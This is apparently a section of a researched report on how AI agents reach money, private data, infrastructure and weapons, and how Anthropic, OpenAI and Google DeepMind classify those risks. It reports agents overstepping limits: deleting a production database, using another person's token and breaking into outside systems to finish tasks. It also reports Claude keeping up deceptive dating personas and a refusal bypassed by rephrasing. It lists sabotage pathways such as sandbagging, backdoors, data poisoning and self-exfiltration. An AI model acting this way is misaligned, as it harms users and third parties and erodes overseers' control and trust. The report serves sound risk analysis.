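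Many of these accidents look like ordinary software and permission errors. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blames the PocketOS loss on the decision to give an agent access to the live system. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes this to a familiar kind of bug involving junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. A program that follows a junction while deleting can erase files somewhere else.

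The remedies are often ordinary too. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to requests from other programs, and the delay would protect a customer from a careless employee just as well as from an agent.

A conventional script with the same access could also have deleted the 48,000 files if it mishandled junctions. But a script in PocketOS's staging environment would most likely have met the mismatched credential, shown an error message and stopped. It wouldn't have searched the company's files for another token or deleted a volume to see if that helped. Abdelwahab stresses that nobody told the agent to delete a database, and that it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else. Railway has an interest in emphasising the agent's part, though Abdelwahab also admits Railway's own faults.

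The GitHub case at Anthropic is even harder to describe as only a permission error. The misplaced token was a permission error, but the model knew the token belonged to someone else and used it anyway, which was a misaligned action by the definitions used here. The PocketOS deletion seems to have been partly a misaligned action and partly a mistake, since the agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task and was probably wrong about what the deletion would do.

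An agent can take this kind of initiative without a hidden motive. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* concludes that Opus 4.6's behaviour is "well explained by the simple goal of completing assigned tasks". Anthropic was judging its own model, but the incidents fit that explanation, since in each one the agent got around an obstacle in a way its user wouldn't have approved.

Agents make old permission errors more dangerous. PocketOS's token had too much access before any agent used it, and it had apparently done no harm. People rarely search a company's files for forgotten tokens, and ordinary scripts use only the tokens they were written to use. An agent looking for ways to finish its task can use any credential it finds, so its real access may be much wider than its owner thinks. Singapore's rule of thumb is that users shouldn't give an agent more authority than they have themselves. That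 wouldn't have protected PocketOS, because the founder presumably had the authority to delete his own database.

Narrower tokens would help, and so would delays like Railway's, at least for deletions, because a database can sit in a queue for two days before it is deleted. But an email reaches its recipient within seconds, and a payment may be gone before anyone knows the agent made it.

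## Can an agent's actions reach money, private lives and the physical world?

An agent that makes a payment only changes numbers in a bank's computers. Before a criminal can spend the money, someone needs an account to receive it and a way to withdraw it. Watching a population, stopping a pump or building a weapon also requires things tool calls alone can't supply, such as a phone company's records or a workshop. The people who control those things can refuse, unless they already work for the attacker.

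### Stolen payments in India

In November 2026, the Indian government's computer emergency response team (CERT-In) and its Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C) warned banks, lenders and payment companies that criminals were using AI agents to steal from them. Ranjan (2026), in *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud*, reports individual thefts of several crore rupees (one crore is 10 million rupees, or roughly $100,000).

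The attackers got in through badly maintained systems and targeted the software that sends out payments automatically. They moved the money into "mule" accounts, which criminals use to receive and pass on stolen funds, and quickly transferred or withdrew it. Then they deleted records, which makes the money harder to trace and recover.

Agents made this much faster. In one campaign, the time between breaking in and doing damage fell from days to a few hours, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). The attackers increasingly chose weekends and holidays, when fewer staff were watching. IANS's *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (2026) reports that they also returned to firms that hadn't fully fixed their weaknesses.

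The criminals did not need to deceive a customer or a bank clerk at any point in this sequence. A later CERT-In advisory described a method closer to deception, in which attackers alter a company's business records or approval arrangements so that its own payment system makes the fraudulent payment. IANS's *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors* (2026) quotes the agency's warning that such a payment can pass all the usual checks. If attackers change a supplier's account number on file, for example, the company will pay a genuine invoice to the wrong account. The manager who approves the payment is relying on a false record, but nobody has had to persuade them of anything, and they have no more reason than usual to refuse.

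CERT-In did not say how much money the altered records had cost or who was responsible. It reported the altered records separately from the attacking agents it had seen, so it isn't clear how many of the records the agents altered.

The attackers still needed the mule accounts, and banks usually want proof of identity before opening one. An agent can get around some of these checks. Anthropic found that the Russian-speaking group that attacked about thirty AI companies had also automated opening accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. But the group also tricked real people into completing identity checks, so it still depended on deception for that step.

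The Indian advisory recommends payment limits, checks on the recipient's name, and monitoring for unusually rapid transactions, according to Free Press Journal's *I4C, CERT-In Warn Banks And Fintech Firms Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks*. Payment limits can remove much of an agent's speed advantage. If a bank capped transfers to any new recipient at 1 million rupees a day, stealing 50 million in a day would take fifty mule accounts, however fast the agent worked.

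### Fraud that needs a victim's consent

Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 fake dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas running on Claude talked with at least 25,000 people and sent them about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 each. The personas had instructions never to admit that they were automated. Users had a limited allowance of messages and matches, and bought in-app coins to get more. The apps involved no break-in, and users lost money only when they chose to spend it.

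Claude couldn't appear on live video calls, so the studio also recruited real people, roughly one for every three AI personas. These recruits made the calls and followed users on social media, which convinced users that the apps were genuine. Another AI model suggested replies for the recruits to send.

The apps relied mostly on persuasion, but they also invented likes and visitors and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic gives no figure for what users lost.

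Extortion falls between the Indian thefts and the dating apps, because the attacker earns nothing from the stolen data until a victim or a buyer pays. The group that attacked the AI companies had earlier stolen about 26 gigabytes from one victim and asked for between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone paid. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate used Claude to develop an online shop for stolen card details, with a map of the cardholders' addresses. The shop also needed customers, who would then have to use the cards without a bank stopping them.

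### The cost of watching many people

Surveillance doesn't depend on the target believing or doing anything. Most people have escaped it because collecting what they write, reading it and deciding whether it matters takes a lot of work. Anthropic describes a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that once employed many teams of analysts. It is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, on targets from Catholic cardinals to private citizens.

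An Iranian organisation used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. At 15 seconds per tweet, one person would need about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, to read them all. An agency that relied on human readers would probably read only the tweets of people it already suspected. With software that reads quickly, it can start with everyone's tweets and use the software to pick out suspects.

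This exposes many more people to the software's mistakes. Suppose one person in 10,000 is an opposition organiser, and the software wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. The list will then contain about a hundred wrongly flagged people for each organiser.

Anyone with a web connection can read public posts, but private calls and messages are harder to reach. In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to do most of the engineering for a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The platform can produce a dossier on any phone number without requiring a court order. Claude did the work of a team of engineers, but the platform was for the state intelligence service, and a consultant acting alone could hardly have connected it to every phone company in the country. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but this did not stop the platform,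 which runs on local models.

A model that can only write text could have produced much of the same code for the consultant to copy. Tools matter more for running a surveillance system every day. One Chinese police unit used Claude's coding agent to query a government database and produce daily reports on politically sensitive incidents.

Some of the operations did use deception. An operator who didn't know Arabic used Claude to write to people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units, and offered them money for information. Claude drafted the messages in the local dialect and translated the replies, but the recipients could still say no.

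A dossier leads to an arrest only if someone acts on it. In one of the Chinese cases, Claude first refused to help with a report on suppressing unrest, then, when asked differently, wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning. Police would have to carry out those measures, but they are a weak safeguard because they work for the state that ordered the surveillance. Anthropic does not link any arrest to the systems it found. It notes that Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented detentions and abductions by Malian security services, but it does not connect them to the platform.

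Individuals can also do this without state backing. The French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations combined the stolen data with earlier leaks, including national health identifiers, to build a search engine with tens of millions of entries. People could use it on anonymous websites to look up a political movement's members and supporters by name. Publishing this information was itself harmful, even without any police action.

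### From the office network to the pump

A water or power company usually has an office network, for uses such as email and billing, and a separate control network for its equipment. The control network includes programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that run pumps and monitor processes. An attacker who can read the company's email may not be able to control its equipment. The attacks on Swiss infrastructure operators, for example, caused no major disruption.

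An attack on the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, shows how much the separation between office and control networks can matter. Claude and OpenAI's GPT models played a central part in the January 2026 intrusion, according to Dragos, an industrial security company cited by SecurityWeek. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes how the attacker used the models to explore the utility's systems, build tools and move through its office network. The attacker then tried to enter the control network and failed, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*. The same campaign targeted nine Mexican government agencies.

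Attacks in the summer of 2026 had physical effects, but how much AI contributed is unclear. Sabin (2026) writes in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* that dozens of water utilities in at least 12 US states reported intrusions. In some towns, hackers affected the water pressure, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. She also cites a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant without affecting the country's wider supply.

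On 19 August, US agencies including the FBI warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against one manufacturer's controllers, a type of device that had played a key role in the water attacks. According to Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, the agencies described this activity as reconnaissance and preparation, and did not say who was behind it. The warning is good evidence that attackers are using AI to prepare for such attacks, but it doesn't establish that AI caused any change in water pressure.

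Experts who spoke to Sabin thought AI mostly saves attackers time and reduces the expertise they need. An attacker might once have had to buy a controller or study its manuals before targeting it. Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security company Frenos, told Greig that preparation is the first half of an attack and that the second half "is cheap" afterwards. Frenos sells protection against such attacks, though, and the attacker in Monterrey prepared extensively without getting through.

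Frenos also tested how well models can plan these attacks by giving ten of them information about industrial targets and asking them to work out the steps to a particular objective. Three produced successful plans in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos considered among the most advanced succeeded only 18% to 32% of the time (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*). The company didn't name any of the models, so outsiders can't easily check the results. A more capable set-up might have raised the scores, but the test measured only planning, not control of equipment.

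A failed attack on industrial equipment can still do damage, because unexpected traffic or commands can disturb the equipment. A clumsy agent might interrupt a water supply without gaining control of it. On an office network, a failed attempt usually changes nothing.

Attackers who want a ransom also have reason to exaggerate what they can do. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates who broke into an energy company said they could remotely control the current in electric car chargers in customers' homes, but Anthropic reports this only as their claim.

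If a control system fails, staff can often run the equipment by hand, though not for long. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The British power plant was reportedly shut for four days.

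### Weapons and their material barriers

The groups that used Claude to develop conventional weapons already had hardware and knew how to work with it. They mostly wanted Claude for software engineering. One group in northern Yemen ran several copies of Claude at once to develop software for guided rockets and missiles. One copy wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

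A small freelance team in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The drones were meant to select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team had tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that any drone flew with it.

Anthropic has also built tests of how well models can develop weapons and locate targets, and finds that models are steadily improving at both. But success in a simulation doesn't provide the parts for a weapon or show that a real rocket will fly.

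Agents can help people buy parts. A purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude, together with agents that operate a web browser, to find suppliers, compare prices and draft requests for goods with both civilian and military uses. The requests concealed who would receive the goods, and he openly stated in his briefings that the aim was to get around European trade controls. Each request looked ordinary on its own. A supplier who recognised the real buyer could have refused, so this part of the operation relied on deception.

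Biological and chemical weapons could do far more harm, but the evidence that AI has brought anyone closer to using them is much weaker. The International AI Safety Report concluded in February 2026 that models can give laboratory instructions, help troubleshoot experiments and answer technical questions, which lowers some barriers. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that the report found substantial uncertainty about how much this raises real-world risk, because producing such weapons also involves practical obstacles.

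The same report's conclusions about hacking were out of date within months. Its conclusions about biology may last longer, because an agent can carry out a whole cyberattack in software, while biological work requires a laboratory however good the model is. A better model might still help someone with little training make better use of a laboratory.

Anthropic's five biological cases involved working scientists in places where the company doesn't offer its models. Their research on dangerous viruses and toxins could serve medicine or weapons, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. In one case, Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical because safeguards had confined the researcher to the company's weakest models. In another, the much stronger Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions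 of adversarial states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic takes these cases as evidence that researchers linked to states of concern routinely get around its access controls, not that biological threats aided by Claude are imminent. Its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a skilled person with dangerous research, but it can no longer say this about its current models.

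Some of these scientists had access to specialised laboratories, so they had already overcome obstacles that would stop most people. For them, AI mainly saves labour. Someone without a laboratory would still need premises, materials and practical skill, and would probably have to deal with suppliers or colleagues who might ask questions.

### Human steps and reversibility

| Destination | Outsiders who could stop it | Can anyone undo the harm? | Evidence |
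|---|---|---|---|
| Payments from company systems | Perhaps nobody before the payment, then bank staff | Only if a bank freezes or recovers the money | Real losses, with the agents' share partly unclear |
| Dating fraud | The victim, at every purchase | Refunds are possible | Real deception on a large scale, with losses unpublished |
| Surveillance | Often nobody | No, once others have copies | Real collection, with no arrests tied to it |
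| Water and power | Operators who notice and take over | Service can return, but injuries may be permanent | Real disruption with AI's part unclear, and a failed attempt in Monterrey |
| Conventional weapons | Suppliers and export officials | No, if someone is killed | Development work and an apparently failed test |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Suppliers, colleagues and inspectors | No, and a disease could spread | Research with possible military uses, and forecasts |

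The table counts only outsiders, because people who work for the attacker are a much weaker check. The dating studio's video callers and the Yemeni rocket engineers did things the AI could not, but they had already joined the project. A state weapons programme can employ hundreds of people with little risk that one of them will refuse or report it, while a lone attacker who needs parts from six honest suppliers could be caught by any of them.

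In most of these areas, the worst and most permanent harms also require the most equipment and outside help, which gives people time to intervene. Surveillance is the exception, because a government that already has the data can sort it without anyone else's agreement, and the people it lists may never find out.

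## How do AI developers classify these channels?

In their safety policies, AI developers mostly classify risks by the disaster a model could cause or the ability it would need to cause it. The policies have headings for biological weapons and AI research, but none for payments, passwords or command shells. This classification helps a developer decide when a new model needs stronger safeguards, but it is less useful to a firm deciding whether to give an agent the password to its customer database.

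Developers can therefore classify a single channel under several risks. An agent with a shell might break into a company's network for a criminal (cyber risk), analyse laboratory data for someone making a toxin (chemical weapons), write code for the next AI model (AI research), or tamper with that model's safety tests (loss of control).

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object to treating hacking ability only as a misuse risk. Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They think policymakers should consider both what a criminal might ask of such a model and what the model would do if given a difficult goal, some autonomy and weakly enforced limits. They wrote this in April 2026, less than three months before OpenAI's agents attacked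 Hugging Face without any criminal directing them.

### Anthropic's four threat models

A threat model is a description of who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and how large the harm could be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, assesses four of them:

- known types of chemical or biological weapon, which individuals or small groups with few resources might obtain with a model's help (risk "very low but not negligible");
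- new types of chemical or biological weapon, which a better-funded team might create and which could do far more damage than COVID-19 ("low risk, but with substantial uncertainty");
- sabotage, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely ("very low but not negligible");
- automated research, in which models speed up a technical field so much that they upset the balance of power, or gain dangerous abilities faster than anyone can manage ("very low").

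Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a capability threshold for each of these, meaning a level of ability at which Anthropic thinks a model needs stronger safeguards. The policy is voluntary, and its current version took effect on 8 July. A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it could significantly help people who have, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use one. It reaches the threshold for new weapons if a team with millions of dollars to spend could use it in place of an expert whose skills only a few hundred people in the world have.

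Anthropic would consider its research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, probably because AI was doing the research. Anthropic defines doubling as two years of progress in one. If the effective scale of AI systems normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in that time, rather than 18-fold.

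Of Anthropic's four thresholds, the sabotage threshold comes closest to a classification by channel because, unlike the others, it depends on access as well as ability. It applies when people rely heavily on a system that can reach sensitive assets and has some capacity to pursue goals on its own and to deceive people. The same model might be below the threshold in a sandbox and above it in an AI company's main codebase.

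Reaching a threshold no longer commits Anthropic to everything it thinks necessary. Before February 2026, it had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* defends the change as more honest than keeping commitments that the company wouldn't follow. But GovAI worries that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

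### Why cyberattacks are not on Anthropic's list

Anthropic chose its threat models by looking for harms that are both large and likely, where AI adds something that other technology doesn't. It also checked each scenario against history and gave extra weight to dangers that are hard to detect early, because preventing them matters more. Sometimes it estimates expected damage by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results.

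Suppose cyberattacks are certain to cost $1 billion this year, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that would cost $20 trillion. The pandemic's expected cost is $2 billion, twice that of the cyberattacks, so it deserves more attention even though it will almost certainly not happen. These numbers are invented, and real estimates for a weapon nobody has built yet are little better than guesses. Anthropic admits that it often reasons informally instead.

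Anthropic's threat reports cover cyber misuse and influence operations. The September 2026 report, for example, described the ShinyHunters thefts and the Central African radio station. Before release, Anthropic also tests each model's hacking abilities and the safeguards against their misuse, and it publishes the results in the model's system card. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for its hacking ability even though the company had no threshold for that ability. Because there is no threshold, outsiders can't hold Anthropic to a published standard for when it should restrict another model.

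Anthropic's choice was easier to defend in February than it is now. The company uses "catastrophic" for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and no known AI-assisted intrusion has come close to either. But agents have become much better at breaking into networks since February, and an attack that disabled many power or water companies at once could plausibly count as catastrophic.

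### Eight pathways to a later catastrophe

Anthropic divides its sabotage threat model into eight pathways, each a specific sequence of events that leads from a model's behaviour towards serious harm. These pathways would each make a later catastrophe more likely, without directly killing large numbers of people.

| Pathway | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | The model keeps doing the work badly on purpose, so research into AI safety becomes slower and less reliable |
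| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Researchers reach a wrong conclusion about something important |
| Code backdoors | A future misaligned model finds it easier to break into the developer's systems |
| Poisoned training data | Later models acquire a harmful goal |
| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | A copy of the model runs on outside computers, beyond its developer's safeguards |
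| Persistent rogue internal deployment | A copy runs unsupervised on the developer's own computers, where it can help with other sabotage |
| Research sabotage at other AI developers | Another company suffers the same kinds of damage |
| Decision sabotage in major governments | Officials make important decisions using information that the model has slanted towards its own ends |

Anthropic justifies the importance the list gives to a buggy experiment by arguing that sabotage can matter nearly as much as the catastrophe it leads to. For example, if sabotage raises the chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 3%, it increases the expected harm from that catastrophe by half. The argument depends on how much one act of sabotage would raise the chance, which nobody has measured.

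Most of the pathways depend on access that somebody gave the model. A developer lets it write code or prepare training data, and the model misuses that access, much as an agent might misuse permission to edit a customer table. The damage may then spread through software or AI systems that other people rely on. Anthropic concentrates on AI companies because models tend to get the most powerful access there first, and because sabotage there could most affect future AI. It thinks governments account for most of the remaining risk.

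A model could carry out decision sabotage through persuasion alone, without tools, by choosing what to tell officials who ask it questions. It would have to give many slanted answers to many people, and no single answer could be obviously biased. In February, Anthropic considered decision sabotage unlikely, partly because governments are slow to adopt new technology and Claude Opus 4.6 showed no consistent goal that would lead it to try.

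Anthropic's threat model covers both misaligned actions and mistakes, whether or not the model aims to do harm. It includes models that pursue dangerous goals only in unusual situations, and innocent mistakes where the stakes are very high. It doesn't cover the loss of one company's database unless that loss somehow makes a global catastrophe more likely.

### The rating rises from "very low" to "low"

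Anthropic first assessed this risk in a trial run in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". The February rating was almost the same. When Mythos Preview appeared in April, Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The system card for Mythos 5 at first listed the risk as "low" in one place, but Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on 25 June.

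Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents in which models under test had reached real organisations' systems. By then Anthropic had renamed the threat model "misalignment in high-stakes settings". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's summary, reports that the rating for known chemical and biological weapons also rose, but that no rating went above "low".

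Anthropic rates the risk in words rather than probabilities, so an outsider can't tell whether it thinks the risk has doubled or grown tenfold. The incidents don't fit neatly into the eight pathways, because the models attacked outside companies to finish a test and weren't trying to weaken safety research or influence a government. They matter more as evidence of how the models behave. Anthropic's case for a very low rating in February relied heavily on its finding that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to pursue harmful goals, and such findings are harder to trust when an agent breaks into an outsider's system to finish its task.

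The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument as eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning that they probably couldn't deliberately evade their developer's oversight. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe and general misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did have one, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that someone would prevent a catastrophe.

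Anthropic also became less sure about automated research. According to Axios, its most concrete tests no longer register improvements between models, and the company saw signs that its models were getting better at doing research on their own. In November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) ("Anthropic has activated part of its safety framework ahead of its stock market listing").

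### METR's review

A company that rates its own models has an interest in the result. GovAI considers the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was glad that Anthropic had disclosed alarming information it could have withheld, and found the August report moderately reassuring, assuming the company hadn't left out the worst.

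In February and March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". The Sabotage Risk Report is nearly identical to the sabotage section of the February Risk Report.

METR was less impressed by the argument, and found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed most about Anthropic's tests for misalignment, because the results might look better than they should if the model can detect that it is being tested. METR also knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

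METR said it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Two incidents that came to light later weaken this reassurance a little. An early version of the model had taken over an outsider's machine in January, which nobody discovered until August, and the released version deleted PocketOS's database in April. Neither was close to a catastrophe, so they don't refute METR's conclusion, but they show that a few weeks without a known major incident is poor evidence about what a model has done.

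Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also reviewed the August assessment for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

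### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers hacking under cybersecurity, one of its three Tracked Categories. The other two are biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement. For each category, OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the "High" threshold, meaning it could make existing routes to severe harm worse, or the "Critical" threshold, meaning it could open up new ones.

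OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. This is stricter than Anthropic's approach, in which a very large harm can make up for a low probability.

Capabilities that might be dangerous but don't yet meet the criteria go into Research Categories, where OpenAI is still working out the threats and how to test for them. OpenAI listed five in April 2025:

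- working autonomously over long periods;
- sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming;
- copying itself and adapting to survive;
- undermining safeguards;
- nuclear and radiological risks.

The first four are all parts of what other developers call loss of control, so OpenAI studies loss of control without giving it a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, points out that cyber is the only category in which a high score triggers safeguards against misalignment. On that reading, a model that was skilled at deceiving its developer but mediocre at hacking could avoid those safeguards. The review also raises the concern that the cyber threshold may be in the wrong place, and notes that OpenAI hadn't decided what to do about a model that reached Critical.

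On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release. The company had reached its conclusion about Astra only the night before the announcement, after tests over the previous few days. Its published threshold for Critical capability gave it a reason to act before anyone had proved that the model was dangerous, and gave outsiders a standard for judging its response.

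According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Under the 2025 framework, it can now release a model at the High level if it considers the safeguards good enough. In May 2026 the company published a separate document on how it meets new legal requirements, but OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

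### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was the third leading developer to adopt such a policy, in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The latest version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is dated 17 April. Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities the model would need. Google calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April it added Tracked Capability Levels, which apply to less extreme harm or to an earlier stage of a risk.

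| Area | What a model must be able to do to reach the threshold |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add harm on a severe scale (with a tracked level for significant but less than severe harm) |
| Cyber | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, adding harm on a severe scale |
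| AI research, acceleration | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate |
| AI research, automation | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control |

For misuse, Google compares the harm with what would happen if nobody had generative AI. The baseline matters because small increases compound. If each new model gives attackers 10% more help than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but after five releases attackers get 61% more help (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61). Anthropic addresses this problem in its threshold for new weapons by comparing today's models with the best ones of 2023.

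Google is more flexible when it decides whether to release a model that has reached a threshold. It may consider whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already available, because its own release would then add little risk. This is reasonable for any single decision, but if every developer reasons this way, each can release a dangerous model because the others have. A similar problem led Anthropic to stop making promises on its own.

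Unlike OpenAI, Google has a threshold for loss of control that doesn't depend on the model's hacking ability. Once a model reaches it, Google periodically assesses the risk, including the risk from using the model inside the company. Google can accept that risk if the model seems very unlikely to misbehave. Such judgements can become outdated within months, as the changes in Anthropic's ratings show.

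### The dispute over persuasion

OpenAI and Google have moved in opposite directions on persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, from late 2023, tracked it alongside weapons and hacking, but the company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

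Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that the company was concerned that people could misuse models to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests, some with human participants.

Anthropic has no persuasion threshold either, though its pathway for government decisions covers one form of persuasion, in which a model influences officials for its own ends. Anthropic's usage policy and threat reports cover people who use Claude to influence voters.

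Experts disagreed about OpenAI's revision as a whole, Fortune reports. Supporters praised the company for publishing it voluntarily, and liked its clearer categories and greater attention to threats such as models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. Critics included Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee.

Persuasion might not qualify under OpenAI's five criteria. The experiments described earlier show that researchers can measure it, but most of the effect on opinion faded within months, and eight weeks of covert argument hardly changed people's views. Harm that develops slowly and can be undone would not meet the criterion that harm be immediate or irreversible. Google makes a similar point in its framework, citing the "lower velocity" of the harm and the possibility of "social defenses". It concludes that the threat doesn't justify security measures that would seriously hold back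 innovation, but it keeps the threshold.

There are two good reasons to keep a persuasion threshold. A reversible belief may still lead to an irreversible action, such as a vote in a close election or an official's order to use force. A threshold also prompts the developer to test a model before release, while misuse investigations start only after someone has begun using it. OpenAI's investigators uncovered the Russian campaign in Latin America, but finding a campaign doesn't show how persuasive the next model will be. Limits on political campaigning also wouldn't do much about a model that manipulates its user without anyone asking it to.

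Google's position seems the most sensible on present evidence, largely because it commits the company to little. Google labels its threshold "exploratory" and expects that it may change substantially. The results so far show that models can out-argue champion debaters, but not that persuasion can cause harm on the scale of a biological weapon. A developer that doesn't test for persuasive ability will find it hard to know when the risk has changed.

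### Where each channel fits

The three schemes agree most closely on biological and chemical weapons and on AI research. They differ on hacking, loss of control and persuasion. None has a threshold for stolen payments, mass surveillance or hijacking.

Much of the harm that agents have done falls into these gaps. The outcomes of the payment thefts in India, the surveillance of 25 million SIM cards in Mali and the deletion at PocketOS would not have reached a threshold at any of the three companies. This is partly justified, because developers wrote these frameworks for the most extreme risks and handle ordinary misuse through other rules. Even so, a model that stays below every threshold can still be unsafe to trust with a company's bank account.

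| Channel | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering systems without permission | No cyber threshold; misuse appears in threat reports and system cards | Cybersecurity, High and Critical | Cyber threshold |
| Misusing granted access | Misalignment threshold, if it could lead to a catastrophe | No threshold; related abilities under study | Stealth and situational awareness, tracked |
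| Moving money or goods | **Gap:** threat reports only | **Gap** | **Gap** |
| Collecting private data | **Gap:** threat reports only | **Gap**, unless hacking is involved | **Gap**, unless hacking is involved |
| Affecting physical things | Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons; the research threshold mentions other weapons, but Anthropic tests only AI research | Biological and chemical, High and Critical; nuclear and radiological under study | Threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
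| Altering software or AI systems others rely on | Misalignment and automated research thresholds | AI self-improvement, High and Critical; sabotage partly under study | AI research thresholds; stealth, tracked |
| Persuasion alone | No threshold; one pathway covers government decisions, and threat reports cover influence operations | Outside the framework since April 2025 | Harmful manipulation, exploratory, since September 2025 |

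## How do governments and standards bodies classify them?

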